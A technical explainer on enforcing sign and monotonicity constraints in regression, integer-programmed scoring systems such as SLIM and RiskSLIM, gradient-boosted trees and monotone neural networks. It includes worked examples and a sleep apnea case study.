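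UniLasso, the method of Chatterjee and colleagues, takes each sign from a regression on that feature alone. It has three steps:

1. Regress the outcome on each feature separately. For each case, use a line fitted to all the other cases to predict its outcome.
2. Use these predictions as new features in a lasso whose coefficients θⱼ must be non-negative.
3. Multiply each θⱼ by the slope from the feature's own regression to get its final coefficient.

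Since θⱼ is never negative, the final coefficient is zero or has the sign of the feature's own slope. A feature with a steeper slope also tends to receive a larger coefficient, because it can have the same effect with a smaller θⱼ and therefore a smaller penalty.

Leaving out each case in turn also helps remove weak features. Omitting a case tilts the line away from it, and if the feature is only weakly related to the outcome, this makes the predictions correlate negatively with the outcome. Chatterjee and colleagues show that this happens when the feature's correlation with the outcome is below about √(2/n), or 0.08 for 300 cases. Such a feature would often need a negative θⱼ, which the constraint forbids, so it tends to drop out. In simulations with 300 cases and 1,000 features, the ordinary lasso kept 54 features on average and uniLasso kept 15. UniLasso kept 66 without the sign constraint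 and 37 when the lines were fitted to all the cases. Prediction errors differed little.

In a dataset of 205 cars, the lasso kept 14 features to predict the price, and seven of them had coefficients with the opposite sign to their univariate slopes. Cars with wider cylinders cost more, for example, but cylinder width had a negative coefficient. UniLasso kept five features with no reversals and had a similar test error. When Chatterjee and colleagues repeated the fit on random subsets of the cars, two uniLasso models typically shared over 80 per cent of their features, compared with 60 per cent for the lasso. On a much larger scale, Richland and colleagues found that uniLasso needed fewer than half as many genetic variants as the lasso to predict coronary heart disease, with test errors only 0.001 apart.

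The method depends on a feature's slope when fitted alone having the same sign as its true coefficient in the joint model. That slope also absorbs the effects of correlated features, so its sign is misleading if these effects have the opposite sign and outweigh the coefficient. A suppressor is the typical case. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest a repair called polishing, which fits an ordinary lasso to whatever uniLasso leaves unexplained and adds the two models together. In their simulation with a suppressor, polishing recovered the missing negative coefficient, but it also added some irrelevant features and lost the guarantee on signs.

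The signs can also come from other data. Medical researchers often publish the slope for each feature but not the patients' records, and uniLasso can use these slopes in its first step. Gress and Davidson fit a ridge regression to a related problem, such as sales of a similar product, and carry over only the signs of its coefficients. This requires less similarity between the two problems than carrying over the coefficients themselves.

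Carrizosa and colleagues base their sign constraints on the correlations among the features and ignore each feature's correlation with the outcome. If the correlation between two features is above a chosen threshold, their coefficients may not have opposite signs, and if it is below the negative of that threshold, they may not have the same sign. Either coefficient may be zero. This is less restrictive than an earlier rule by Bertsimas and King, which allows only one feature of a highly correlated pair into the model. In the late-payments example, it gives coefficients of 0 and 0.5, as the experts' constraints did. Both approaches rule out the opposite-signed coefficients that make a suppressor useful.

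The rule specifies which signs must agree without specifying what they are, and this makes the problem harder to solve. Two positive coefficients are permitted and so are two negative ones, but the average of (2, 1) and (−1, −2) is (0.5, −0.5), which is not. The permitted set is therefore not convex, and clipping no longer works. Carrizosa and colleagues instead give each feature two yes-or-no variables, pⱼ for a positive coefficient and mⱼ for a negative one. For a positively correlated pair i and j they require

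pᵢ + mⱼ ≤ 1 and mᵢ + pⱼ ≤ 1

Two further inequalities connect these variables to the coefficient:

εpⱼ − Mmⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ Mpⱼ − εmⱼ

M is a number larger than any plausible coefficient, and ε is the smallest size that a non-zero coefficient may have. If pⱼ and mⱼ are both 0, the coefficient is zero. If pⱼ is 1 and mⱼ is 0, the coefficient lies between ε and M. The result is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In the worst case, the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of features.

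## How are sign constraints written into integer programs for scoring systems?

A scoring system is a linear classifier with a few small whole-number coefficients, so people can apply it by hand. Doctors use the CHADS₂ score, for example, to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. In the table that Ustun and Rudin (2016) reproduce in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, a score of 0 corresponds to a stroke risk of 1.9 per cent and a score of 6 to a risk of 18.2 per cent.

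All the coefficients in CHADS₂ are positive because a panel of experts chose them. Other scores are derived from data. The designers of SAPS II, which predicts deaths in intensive care, multiplied the coefficients of a logistic regression by 10 and rounded them. Doing the same with a sign-constrained regression would preserve the signs, because rounding never makes a positive number negative. But rounding can badly reduce accuracy. Ustun and Rudin tested it on spam detection with 4,601 e-mails, allowing at most five features and coefficients between −5 and 5. Simple rounding left only one feature in the model and gave an AUC of 0.620. Rescaling the coefficients before rounding, so that the largest became 5, raised the AUC to 0.875. Optimising the integer coefficients directly gave 0.928.

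### The program behind SLIM

Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, describe a method of direct optimisation, abbreviated to SLIM. Its objective has three parts:

minimise (share of cases misclassified) + C₀ × (number of features used) + ε × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

The first term of the objective is the 0-1 loss, which counts each misclassified case as 1 and every other case as 0. The hinge and logistic losses are convex approximations of it. The second term adds a penalty, C₀, for each feature in the model. If C₀ is 0.01, a feature enters the model only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. The third term only breaks ties. The scores x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ classify every case identically, and a tiny penalty ε on coefficient size makes the solver choose the smaller coefficients without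 reducing accuracy.

To write this as an integer program, the modeller adds some variables that record what the coefficients do. Let eᵢ be 1 if the model misclassifies case i, uⱼ be 1 if it uses feature j, and aⱼ be the absolute value of wⱼ. Outcomes yᵢ are +1 or −1, and Λ is the largest coefficient allowed, often 10. The program is then:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ + Σⱼ (C₀uⱼ + εaⱼ)

subject to

1. Mᵢeᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(w₀ + w₁xᵢ₁ + … + wₚxᵢₚ) for every case i
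2. −Λuⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ Λuⱼ for every feature j
3. −aⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ aⱼ for every feature j
4. wⱼ is a whole number from −Λ to Λ, and eᵢ and uⱼ are 0 or 1

The first line detects errors. If the score has the correct sign and a size of at least a small margin γ, the right-hand side is zero or negative and eᵢ can be 0. Otherwise the right-hand side is positive and eᵢ must be 1. The constant Mᵢ must be large enough that setting eᵢ to 1 satisfies the inequality however wrong the score is. This is called a big-M constraint. The second line is also a big-M constraint, which forces wⱼ to zero when uⱼ is 0 and otherwise lets it range between −Λ and Λ. The third line makes aⱼ at least as large as the coefficient, and the penalty ε keeps it from being any larger.

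When all features are 0 or 1, every score is a whole number, so any margin between 0 and 1 works. For other features, Ustun and Rudin use 0.1. This assumes that every correctly classified case has a score at least 0.1 away from zero, and the program counts any that doesn't as an error.

### Sign constraints as bounds

A sign constraint changes only the last line of the program. A free coefficient can take any of the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10. The modeller changes this range to 0 to 10 for an increasing feature and to −10 to 0 for a decreasing one. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, call these "sign-constrained integers". Their example comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who thought that frequent fighting makes a marriage less happy. A modeller who agrees can restrict the coefficient for fighting to zero or below.

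The bounds need no new variables. When wⱼ cannot be negative, it equals its absolute value, so the program can drop aⱼ and use wⱼ in the objective instead.

The modeller has to check which outcome is coded +1, because reversing the codes reverses the correct sign of every coefficient. Two papers on SLIM that use the same breast tumour dataset illustrate the risk. Ustun and colleagues give a score in which higher values of three cell measurements point to cancer. In a later paper, Ustun and Rudin label a tumour as benign if four times the uniformity of cell size plus twice the bare-nuclei measurement exceeds 17. The bare-nuclei measurement has a positive coefficient in both scores, so one of the labels is presumably reversed. If the codes were reversed, sign constraints would force the solver to set useful coefficients to zero or give them the wrong sign.

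A binding sign constraint sets the coefficient to zero under a convex loss, but not necessarily under the 0-1 loss. Suppose that a single feature takes the value 0 in three positive cases, 1 in four negative cases and 2 in two positive cases. With a negative coefficient, the best model classifies only the zeros as positive and makes two errors. With a positive coefficient, it classifies only the twos as positive and makes three. Without the feature, the model has to put all nine cases in one class and makes at least four errors. If the modeller forbids a negative coefficient and the penalty per feature is small, the best remaining model therefore keeps the feature with a positive coefficient, even though a negative one fits the data better.

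### Why the bounds can speed up solving

Ustun and Rudin mention that sign constraints may also speed up solving, because they leave fewer possible coefficient vectors. Ten features give 21¹⁰ possible vectors, or about 17 trillion. Constraining all ten signs leaves 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, a 643-fold reduction. Solving time does not fall in proportion, because solvers do not try every vector. The smaller set also tightens a theoretical bound on the test error.

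Sign constraints can also speed up the solver by allowing smaller constants Mᵢ. A solver typically uses branch-and-bound search. It first lets the whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the objective. It then splits the problem into parts, for example one with eᵢ = 0 and one with eᵢ = 1, and computes a bound for each. It can discard any part whose bound is no better than the objective value of a solution it already has. Large constants can put the bounds far below the true values, which slows the search.

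With no intercept, a positive case with two features equal to 1 has a score of w₁ + w₂. If both coefficients range from −10 to 10, the lowest possible score is −20, so a margin of 0.1 requires Mᵢ to be 0.1 + 20 = 20.1. If neither coefficient can be negative, the lowest score is 0 and Mᵢ falls to 0.1.

If both coefficients are zero, the model gets this case wrong, and the first line of the program requires Mᵢeᵢ ≥ 0.1. With Mᵢ = 20.1, eᵢ = 0.005 can satisfy this in the relaxed problem, so the mistake counts as only half a per cent of an error. With Mᵢ = 0.1, eᵢ has to be 1, so the mistake counts as a whole error.

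The effect is usually weaker than in this example. For a negative case with the same features, the worst score is +20 with or without the constraints, so Mᵢ stays at 20.1. Allowing an intercept between −100 and 100, a range that Ustun and Rudin use, adds 100 to each constant. For the positive case, the constraints would then reduce Mᵢ only from 120.1 to 100.1. A modeller who wants the faster search should therefore also bound the intercept tightly.

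### Threshold rules with an unknown sign

Many scoring systems split a continuous feature into yes-or-no rules, such as "body mass index of at least 30". If each rule has its own coefficient, the total can rise and fall as the feature increases. Suppose rules at 25, 30 and 40 have coefficients of 3, −2 and 4. As body mass index rises, the total goes from 0 to 3, falls to 1 and then rises to 5.

If the modeller knows the direction of the effect, bounds of 0 to 10 on all three coefficients prevent this. The problem is harder when the effect should be consistent but its direction is unknown in advance. The coefficients must then be all non-negative or all non-positive. The set of allowed coefficients is not convex, as with the sign-agreement rule of Carrizosa and colleagues, so clipping does not work.

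Ustun and Rudin handle this case in a version of SLIM for threshold rules. They give each feature j one extra yes-or-no variable, δⱼ, which is 1 if the coefficients of its rules are at least zero and 0 if they are at most zero. For the coefficient wⱼₜ of each rule t, the following inequalities express this:

−Λ(1 − δⱼ) ≤ wⱼₜ ≤ Λδⱼ

A coefficient's range is 0 to Λ if δⱼ is 1 and −Λ to 0 if δⱼ is 0. All the rules for a feature share the same δⱼ, so their coefficients' signs must agree, and the solver chooses the direction that fits better. Ten such features have 1,024 combinations of directions, but branch-and-bound search can discard many of them without solving each one.

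Agreement in sign is enough to make the feature's total effect monotone. If the rules have the form "x is at least vₜ", the total effect is

f(x) = wⱼ₁ × [x ≥ v₁] + wⱼ₂ × [x ≥ v₂] + …

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Between two thresholds f is constant, and at vₜ it jumps by wⱼₜ. If no coefficient is negative, every jump goes up or has size zero, so f never falls. If no coefficient is positive, it never rises. Conversely, one positive and one negative coefficient would give one jump in each direction. Ustun and Rudin call the relationship "strictly" monotone, but f is flat between thresholds, so it is monotone only in the weaker sense that it never reverses.

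The argument depends on how the modeller writes the rules. A rule of the form "x is below v" needs the opposite sign, because it stops applying as x rises. For separate bands, such as "between 25 and 30", matching signs don't guarantee monotonicity, as the earlier example of missed payments showed.

A continuous feature can produce almost as many thresholds as there are cases, so the program penalizes each additional rule and limits the number of rules per feature, for instance to three. If the solver chooses the direction of a feature's effect, the effect will be consistent, but its direction may be wrong.

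This constraint is also available outside scoring systems. *Sign Coherence Constraint* (2024) documents an R function that forces any chosen group of coefficients in a generalised linear model to share a sign. Its big-M constant is 100 by default. In an encoding like the one above, this constant also limits the size of the coefficients, so a modeller whose features need larger ones should rescale the features or raise the constant.

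### A scoring system for sleep apnea

Ustun and Rudin applied SLIM with doctors at the Massachusetts General Hospital Sleep Laboratory. They wanted to screen patients for obstructive sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The data covered 1,922 patients and 33 yes-or-no features about their health and sleep habits. About 77 per cent of the patients had the condition. The doctors set three requirements:

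- The false positive rate, the share of patients without apnea that the model flags, could be at most 20 per cent.
- The model could use at most five features.
- The coefficients had to agree with established risk factors. High blood pressure, for example, could not lower the predicted risk.

Each requirement became a constraint in the program. The average of eᵢ over the patients without apnea had to be at most 0.2, the sum of the uⱼ had to be at most 5, and the sign constraints were bounds on the coefficients. Ustun and Rudin also weighted the errors so that missing one patient with apnea cost as much as flagging every patient without it. The solver therefore looked for the highest true positive rate (the share of patients with apnea that the model flags) within the limits. It produced this model:

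| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

The model predicts apnea if the total is more than 1. The two rules for body mass index have the same sign, so its effect rises in steps from 0 to 2 to 4 points.

For a man, any one of the first three features is enough for a positive prediction. A woman needs at least 8 points from the other rows. The doctors summarised the requirement for women as a body mass index of at least 40 together with either an age of at least 60 or high blood pressure. This summary leaves out women aged 60 or over with high blood pressure, who score at least 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the model predicts apnea whatever their weight.

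Ustun and Rudin estimated performance by tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the rest and repeats this for each tenth. They compared SLIM with eight other methods. Only the lasso and the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, also met all three requirements:

| Method | Features in final model | True positive rate | False positive rate |
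|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Elastic net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Ridge (too many features) | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |

The lasso's low true positive rate is partly due to its low false positive rate. But when Ustun and Rudin compared the methods at a range of false positive rates, SLIM still outperformed both the lasso and the elastic net. Both needed at least eight features to detect as many cases as SLIM did with five. All the SLIM models had sign constraints, so the experiment does not measure how the constraints affected performance.

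The sign constraints hold for every future patient because they apply to the coefficients, whereas the limit on false positives applies only to the training data. SLIM's false positive rate averaged 19.7 per cent in training and slightly exceeded the limit in testing. The rate rose more in an earlier model that Ustun and Rudin built for a slightly broader diagnosis, with ten features chosen from 112, going from 19.9 per cent in training to 25.1 per cent in testing.

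### Solvers for risk scores

SLIM gives a yes-or-no answer. A risk score converts the total into a probability, so users can choose the cut-off later. RiskSLIM, the method of *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, therefore replaces the 0-1 loss with the logistic loss and keeps the charge per feature and the whole-number coefficients. The user supplies the set of permitted coefficients, so sign constraints again take the form of bounds. Ustun and Rudin list other requirements that the program can handle:

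- The model may include an indicator for male or for female, but not both.
- If it includes sex, it must also include high blood pressure or obesity.
- It may use at most three age thresholds.
- It must predict a risk of at least 90 per cent for a specified group.
- The rates of positive predictions in two groups must be within a certain ratio.

Integer programming solvers work best with linear functions, but the logistic loss is curved, so RiskSLIM approximates it from below with tangent planes, called cuts. Because the loss is convex, it never falls below these planes, so minimising the approximation gives a lower bound on the objective. The best whole-number solution found so far gives an upper bound. The optimality gap is the difference between the two bounds divided by the upper bound. A gap of zero proves that no permitted score has a lower objective.

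The standard version of this method solves a complete integer program after each new cut, and these programs become harder as cuts accumulate. On simulated data with 50,000 cases and 20 features, the standard version stalled at the 86th round and still had a poor solution after six hours. RiskSLIM instead runs a single branch-and-bound search and adds a cut whenever the search reaches a whole-number solution. On the same data, RiskSLIM was within 10 per cent of the optimum after nine minutes and found the optimal score after 234 minutes.

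*FasterRisk* (2022) gives up the proof of optimality for speed and aims to produce good scores within a few minutes on a small computer. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression with few features and bounded coefficients, which need not be whole numbers.
2. Search for other models with few features that fit almost as well.
3. Convert each model into a score with whole-number coefficients. The method can multiply the coefficients by a common factor before rounding, which reduces the damage from rounding.

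Each coefficient must lie between −5 and 5 by default, and users can set the bounds separately for each one. Bounds of 0 and 5 impose a sign constraint that keeps the coefficient from being negative.

GroupFasterRisk, from *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023), adds monotonicity constraints and a hard limit on the number of original variables. Its designers criticise FasterRisk for lacking both, because without monotonicity constraints a feature's effect can rise and fall unrealistically. A modeller who knows the direction of the effect can still make it monotone in FasterRisk by writing the feature as "at least" rules and bounding all their coefficients on the same side of zero. GroupFasterRisk also returns several scores of similar accuracy that all satisfy the constraints, so doctors can choose among them.

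| Solver | Loss | How to set signs | Proof of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0-1 | Bounds on each coefficient | Yes, if the search finishes |
| RiskSLIM | Logistic | Bounds on each coefficient | Yes, or a gap |
| FasterRisk | Logistic | Bounds on each coefficient | No |
| GroupFasterRisk | Logistic | Bounds and monotonicity constraints | No |

More recent work has mostly changed what the solver optimises. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses thresholds and whole-number coefficients together, without a list of rules prepared in advance. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) maximises a substitute for the AUC that is easier to optimise. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net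 Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) maximise the value of correct positive predictions minus a penalty for false alarms, over a range of cut-offs, and test their method on public datasets and a large set of credit records. Since these methods also have whole-number coefficients as variables, one-sided bounds on those coefficients would be a natural addition.

A score can have small integer weights with sensible signs and still be impractical. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) points out that scores whose items have different weights are better suited to unhurried decisions, or to being computed in advance by software, than to urgent arithmetic at the bedside.

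### What integer programs add over clipping, and the computing time

Clipping is enough to enforce sign constraints alone when the loss is convex. An integer program is useful when the coefficients must also be whole numbers, when coefficients must share a sign that isn't known in advance, or when the number of features or the error rate is limited. In their sleep apnea study, Ustun and Rudin needed only one combination of settings for SLIM. They tried 39,000 combinations for the lasso and 975,000 for the elastic net, of which 4.8 per cent and 1.0 per cent, respectively, met all three of the study's requirements.

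The other benefit is that a modeller can measure exactly how much the sign constraints reduce training performance by solving the program with and without them, provided both solutions are provably optimal. If the solver stops with an optimality gap, the difference may come from the unfinished search instead of the constraints. Convex methods allow a similar comparison, but only for a convex loss and before rounding.

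An optimality gap often remains when the solver stops. Ustun and Rudin ran RiskSLIM for up to 20 minutes on six datasets, with at most five features per model, and it proved its solution optimal on two of them. The gaps on the other four were 3.5, 3.9, 9.7 and 27.8 per cent. RiskSLIM still had the best test AUC on five of the six datasets, counting ties. Another method rounded the coefficients of 1,100 penalised regressions, improved the results by adjusting one coefficient at a time, and kept the best scoring system. Its test AUC was never more than about 0.02 below RiskSLIM's, though it may need a lot of computation. Ustun and Rudin report a larger advantage for RiskSLIM when the constraints are more complicated.

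SLIM is also harder to solve because its program contains a yes-or-no variable for every case. Ustun and Rudin compared the 0-1 and logistic losses on simulated data with five features and up to ten million cases. With cuts, the logistic version took 310 seconds on the largest dataset. Given the same time as the logistic version, the 0-1 version had higher training error on datasets of 5,000 cases or more. This time limit was deliberately severe, and SLIM often does well with more time. When Ustun and colleagues allowed up to an hour per model, the solver often found the best solution early and spent the remaining time proving it optimal.

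Solving time depends on more than the number of cases. With ten minutes per program, the solver proved all the SLIM models optimal on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, where a simple score perfectly separates the poisonous from the edible ones, but it did not do so on a dataset of 303 heart patients. Ustun and Rudin found that highly correlated features slow RiskSLIM down, because many different scores are about equally good and the solver has to rule out each of them. Correlated features are also a common reason for unexpected signs, so the search can be slowest on the datasets where sign constraints are most likely to bind.

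## How is monotonicity enforced in trees, boosted ensembles and neural networks?

A decision tree consists of yes-or-no questions about a case, such as whether a borrower has missed at least two payments, and the answers lead to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The effect of a feature depends on all the leaves below every question about it, rather than on a coefficient that could be bounded.

Suppose a tree first splits borrowers by missed payments. The average risk of default is 0.2 for those with fewer than two and 0.6 for the rest, as an expert would expect. The algorithm then splits both groups by whether the borrower owns or rents a home:

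| | Fewer than two missed payments | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Renters | 0.50 | 0.45 |

For renters, the predicted risk now falls from 0.50 to 0.45 as missed payments rise. The split on missed payments was in the right order, but later splits on an unconstrained feature caused the violation, so checking each split on its own is not enough.

### Splits with a ceiling and a floor

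Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost is a widely used library for this method. The code in XGBoost's *split_evaluator.h* enforces monotonicity in three steps:

1. For each possible split, compute the best value for each side and clip it to the limits that apply at that point in the tree.
2. If the split is on a constrained feature and the two values are in the wrong order, set its gain (the improvement in fit) to minus infinity, so that the algorithm never chooses it.
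3. After a split, pass the existing limits down to both sides. If the feature is constrained, also make the midpoint of the two values a ceiling for the side that should be lower and a floor for the other.

In the example, the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.4, so every later leaf must stay at or below 0.4 for borrowers with fewer than two missed payments and at or above 0.4 for the others. The 0.50 for renters in the first group becomes 0.40, and the other three values do not change. The predicted risk for renters now rises with missed payments, from 0.40 to 0.45.

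The limits tighten further down the tree. If the algorithm splits the left branch again, into borrowers with no missed payments (0.1) and borrowers with one (0.3), the new midpoint is 0.2. Leaves for the first group can't exceed 0.2, and leaves for the second must lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

This works because any two borrowers who differ only in missed payments follow the same path until a question about missed payments separates them. From there, the borrower with fewer missed payments can only reach leaves with values at or below the midpoint, and the other can only reach leaves with values at or above it. If no question separates them, they reach the same leaf. This reasoning doesn't depend on the training data, so it also covers combinations of values that never occurred there.

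A boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees. If fₖ(x) ≤ fₖ(x′) for every tree fₖ, the total for x is no higher than the total for x′. Multiplying each tree by a positive learning rate doesn't change this. In a classifier, the total is usually the log odds of the positive class, so the predicted probability is monotone too.

A sum of trees can be monotone even if one of the trees is not, for instance when one tree falls by 0.1 at a point where another rises by 0.3. Constraining every tree is therefore stricter than necessary.

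The constraint removes real patterns as well as accidental ones. The scikit-learn example *Monotonic Constraints* uses 1,000 artificial cases in which the outcome follows a rising trend in one feature and a falling trend in another, with regular waves around both. The data contain very little random noise, so the waves are part of the true relationship. The unconstrained model reproduces them, while the constrained one follows only the trends.

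### Why a cautious rule rejects harmless splits

The midpoint is a safe limit, but it is often stricter than monotonicity requires. Suppose the risk for renters with two or more missed payments had been 0.58 instead of 0.45. A value of 0.50 for renters with fewer missed payments would then have preserved monotonicity, but the ceiling would still have cut it to 0.40. If the algorithm next tried to split these renters into groups with risks of 0.45 and 0.55, clipping would set both to 0.40, so the split would have no gain and the algorithm would not make it.

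Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, propose two looser rules. In their example, a split on a constrained feature gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. A split on another feature then divides the right side into regions with values of 0.5 and 0.8. On the left, a group with a true value of 0.7 lies directly opposite the 0.8 region, so its true value would violate nothing. The three rules treat this group differently:

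| Rule | Ceiling for the group | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Faster new rule | 0.5, the lowest value anywhere on the right | 0.5 |
| Slower new rule | 0.8, the value directly opposite | 0.7 |

The new rules need more bookkeeping because the limits depend on leaves that are still changing. After each split below a constrained one, the algorithm climbs back up the tree and down the opposite branches to update their limits. The faster rule stores one floor and one ceiling per leaf. The slower one stores them for every feature and threshold, and Auguste and colleagues report that it can take up to twice as long in extreme cases.

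Looser limits don't help when the order check rejects a split. Suppose missed payments raise the risk among both owners and renters, but in one branch most borrowers who missed payments are owners, whose risk is low. Borrowers who missed payments can then have a lower average risk than those who didn't, as in Simpson's paradox, and the algorithm rejects the split. If it had separated owners from renters first, it could have split both groups on missed payments.

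Auguste and colleagues also discourage constrained splits near the top of the tree, which limit most of the later leaves. They multiply the gain of such a split by a factor that increases with depth. With their penalty parameter set to 2, the factor is 0 at the first two levels, 0.5 at the third and 0.75 at the fourth. They tested the methods on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year and requiring that the prediction never fall as age, education or weekly working hours rose. Compared with the midpoint rule, the faster new rule with this penalty reduced the loss by up to 1 per cent early in training and by about 0.1 per cent later on.

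### XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost

The three main boosting libraries let the modeller set the direction of the monotonic constraint for each feature. They differ in how they grow trees and in how tightly they limit leaf values.

By default, XGBoost grows a tree level by level and uses the midpoint rule. To save time, it can group a feature's values into bins and consider splits only at their edges. The XGBoost documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* warns that this can make constrained trees needlessly shallow, because the constraints may eliminate every remaining candidate split. It suggests using more bins. Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost has also supported constraints in trees that predict several outcomes at once. If the values on the two sides of a split are in the wrong order for one outcome, XGBoost makes them equal.

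LightGBM has three settings for monotonicity. The default, "basic", is the midpoint rule, which "over-constrains the predictions" according to the documentation. A loss of accuracy under the default may therefore come from the midpoint rule rather than from monotonicity itself. "Intermediate" and "advanced" correspond to the faster and slower rules of Auguste and colleagues, respectively. A separate option sets the penalty on early constrained splits.

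CatBoost uses the same split at every node of a level, which makes its trees symmetric. A tree with three splits has eight leaves. If only one split uses the constrained feature, the leaves form four pairs that differ only in the outcome of that split, and the tree is monotone exactly when the values in all four pairs are in the right order. A single midpoint doesn't have to separate all the leaf values on one side of the split from all those on the other.

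CatBoost's monotonicity must come from restrictions on the splits and leaf values. Koklev, who measured the loss of accuracy from constraints in all three libraries, mentions these restrictions but also writes that CatBoost preserves monotonicity by combining symmetric trees with shrinkage, which multiplies the model by a factor slightly below 1 in each round. According to CatBoost's documentation, the default amount of shrinkage does depend on whether there are monotonicity constraints. But shrinkage can't make a model monotone, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change where the model's output rises or falls.

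Some settings limit or remove the guarantee. When LightGBM fits a linear model in each leaf instead of a constant, it enforces the constraints when choosing splits but not when fitting the linear models. Neither LightGBM nor CatBoost constrains categorical features, whose values have no natural order, and CatBoost supports the constraints only on CPUs, not GPUs. By default, CatBoost treats a missing value as lower than every recorded one, so under an increasing constraint on the number of missed payments, a borrower with no recorded figure would never get a higher predicted risk than an otherwise identical borrower with one.

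### Networks with non-negative weights

A neural network passes the features through several layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies an activation function σ to the result. In matrix form, a layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where W contains the weights and b the constants. A feature reaches the output by many paths, and a negative weight on one of them can reverse its effect. The oldest way to prevent this, which *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces to Archer and Wang in 1993, is to make every weight non-negative and use activation functions that never fall. Some malware detectors use this design so that adding harmless content to a file can't lower its score.

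*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a paper on predicting how materials behave, proves monotonicity one layer at a time. When an input rises, the weighted sums in the first layer cannot fall, because the weights are non-negative, and the layer's outputs cannot fall, because the activation function is non-decreasing. These outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same argument applies to each later layer.

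To keep the weights non-negative during training, the paper replaces each weight with the square of an unrestricted number v. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust v without a clipping step. But v² has zero slope at v = 0, so a weight that is exactly zero stays there even if a positive value would improve the fit. Other designs use the absolute value of v instead.

A feature with a decreasing effect must have non-positive weights in the first layer. The modeller can leave a feature's first-layer weights unconstrained if the direction of its effect is unknown, but all later weights must still be non-negative.

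### The convexity problem

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which is non-decreasing and convex. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is therefore monotone, but it is also convex. This is because adding convex functions with non-negative weights and then applying ReLU gives another convex function. As a feature rises, its effect can therefore become steeper but never level off.

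Suppose the score for default risk should be 0, 1 and 1 for borrowers with zero, one and two missed payments. A convex function of this feature can't have a middle value above the average of the outer two, so its best fit in squared error is a straight line with values 0.17, 0.67 and 1.17, even with more data or more units.

In a classifier, the restriction applies to the score before the S-shaped curve turns it into a probability. It also limits the shape of the classes. If the network scores two borrowers below the cut-off, it must also score a borrower whose features are exactly halfway between theirs below the cut-off. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes that a network with convex, non-decreasing activations is convex in all its inputs if the weights after the first layer are non-negative. Such a network cannot represent an age effect that rises and then falls, even if the modeller placed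 no constraint on age.

Ordinary ReLU networks can represent non-convex functions because their negative weights allow subtraction. *Hidden Monotonicity* shows how to write any such network as the difference between two networks with non-negative weights. Subtracting a convex function can make a curve level off, but it can also make it fall, so a monotone network needs another way to represent curves that level off.

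### Designs that remove the limit

Bounded activation functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, are one solution, because they level off on both sides. But Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that these functions make training harder. A sigmoid has almost no slope where it levels off, so the training algorithm gets little information about how to change the weights. A network built from bounded functions is also bounded, so it can't continue a trend beyond the data.

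Runje and Shankaranarayana's 2023 design divides the units of a layer among three activation functions. The first is convex, like ReLU, the second is its concave mirror image, and the third is bounded. All three are non-decreasing, so the network stays monotone. The modeller must choose in advance how many units use each function.

Sartor and colleagues show that the bounded function is unnecessary. The mirror image of ReLU is min(0, z), which rises and then stays flat. Placing ReLU after it gives

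max(0, min(0, αx − 0.5) + 1)

This expression is 0 when αx is at most −0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at αx = 0.5, and stays there. With a large α it is almost a sudden step, which neither function could produce alone. Sartor and colleagues use such steps to prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points, if the layers alternate between functions that are flat on the left and functions that are flat on the right. Earlier results with the same number of layers applied only to units that jump abruptly from one value to another, which gradient descent can't train.

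They also prove that ordinary ReLU units are enough if every weight is non-positive instead of non-negative. Each layer then reverses the direction of the effect, so an even number of layers restores it, and the repeated change of sign replaces the mirror image. In their final design, the sign of each weight determines which version of the activation function applies, so training needs no restriction on the weights. For example, a positive weight can multiply σ(z) and a negative weight σ(−z). Because σ(−z) falls as z rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises with z.

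*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses maxima and minima to make the function nonlinear. Its Max-Monotone Networks have several branches, most of which compute several weighted sums with non-negative weights, take the largest, and pass it through a small monotone network with a single input. The output is the minimum over all branches, which allows the function to level off, as min(x, 1) does. The paper proves that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function.

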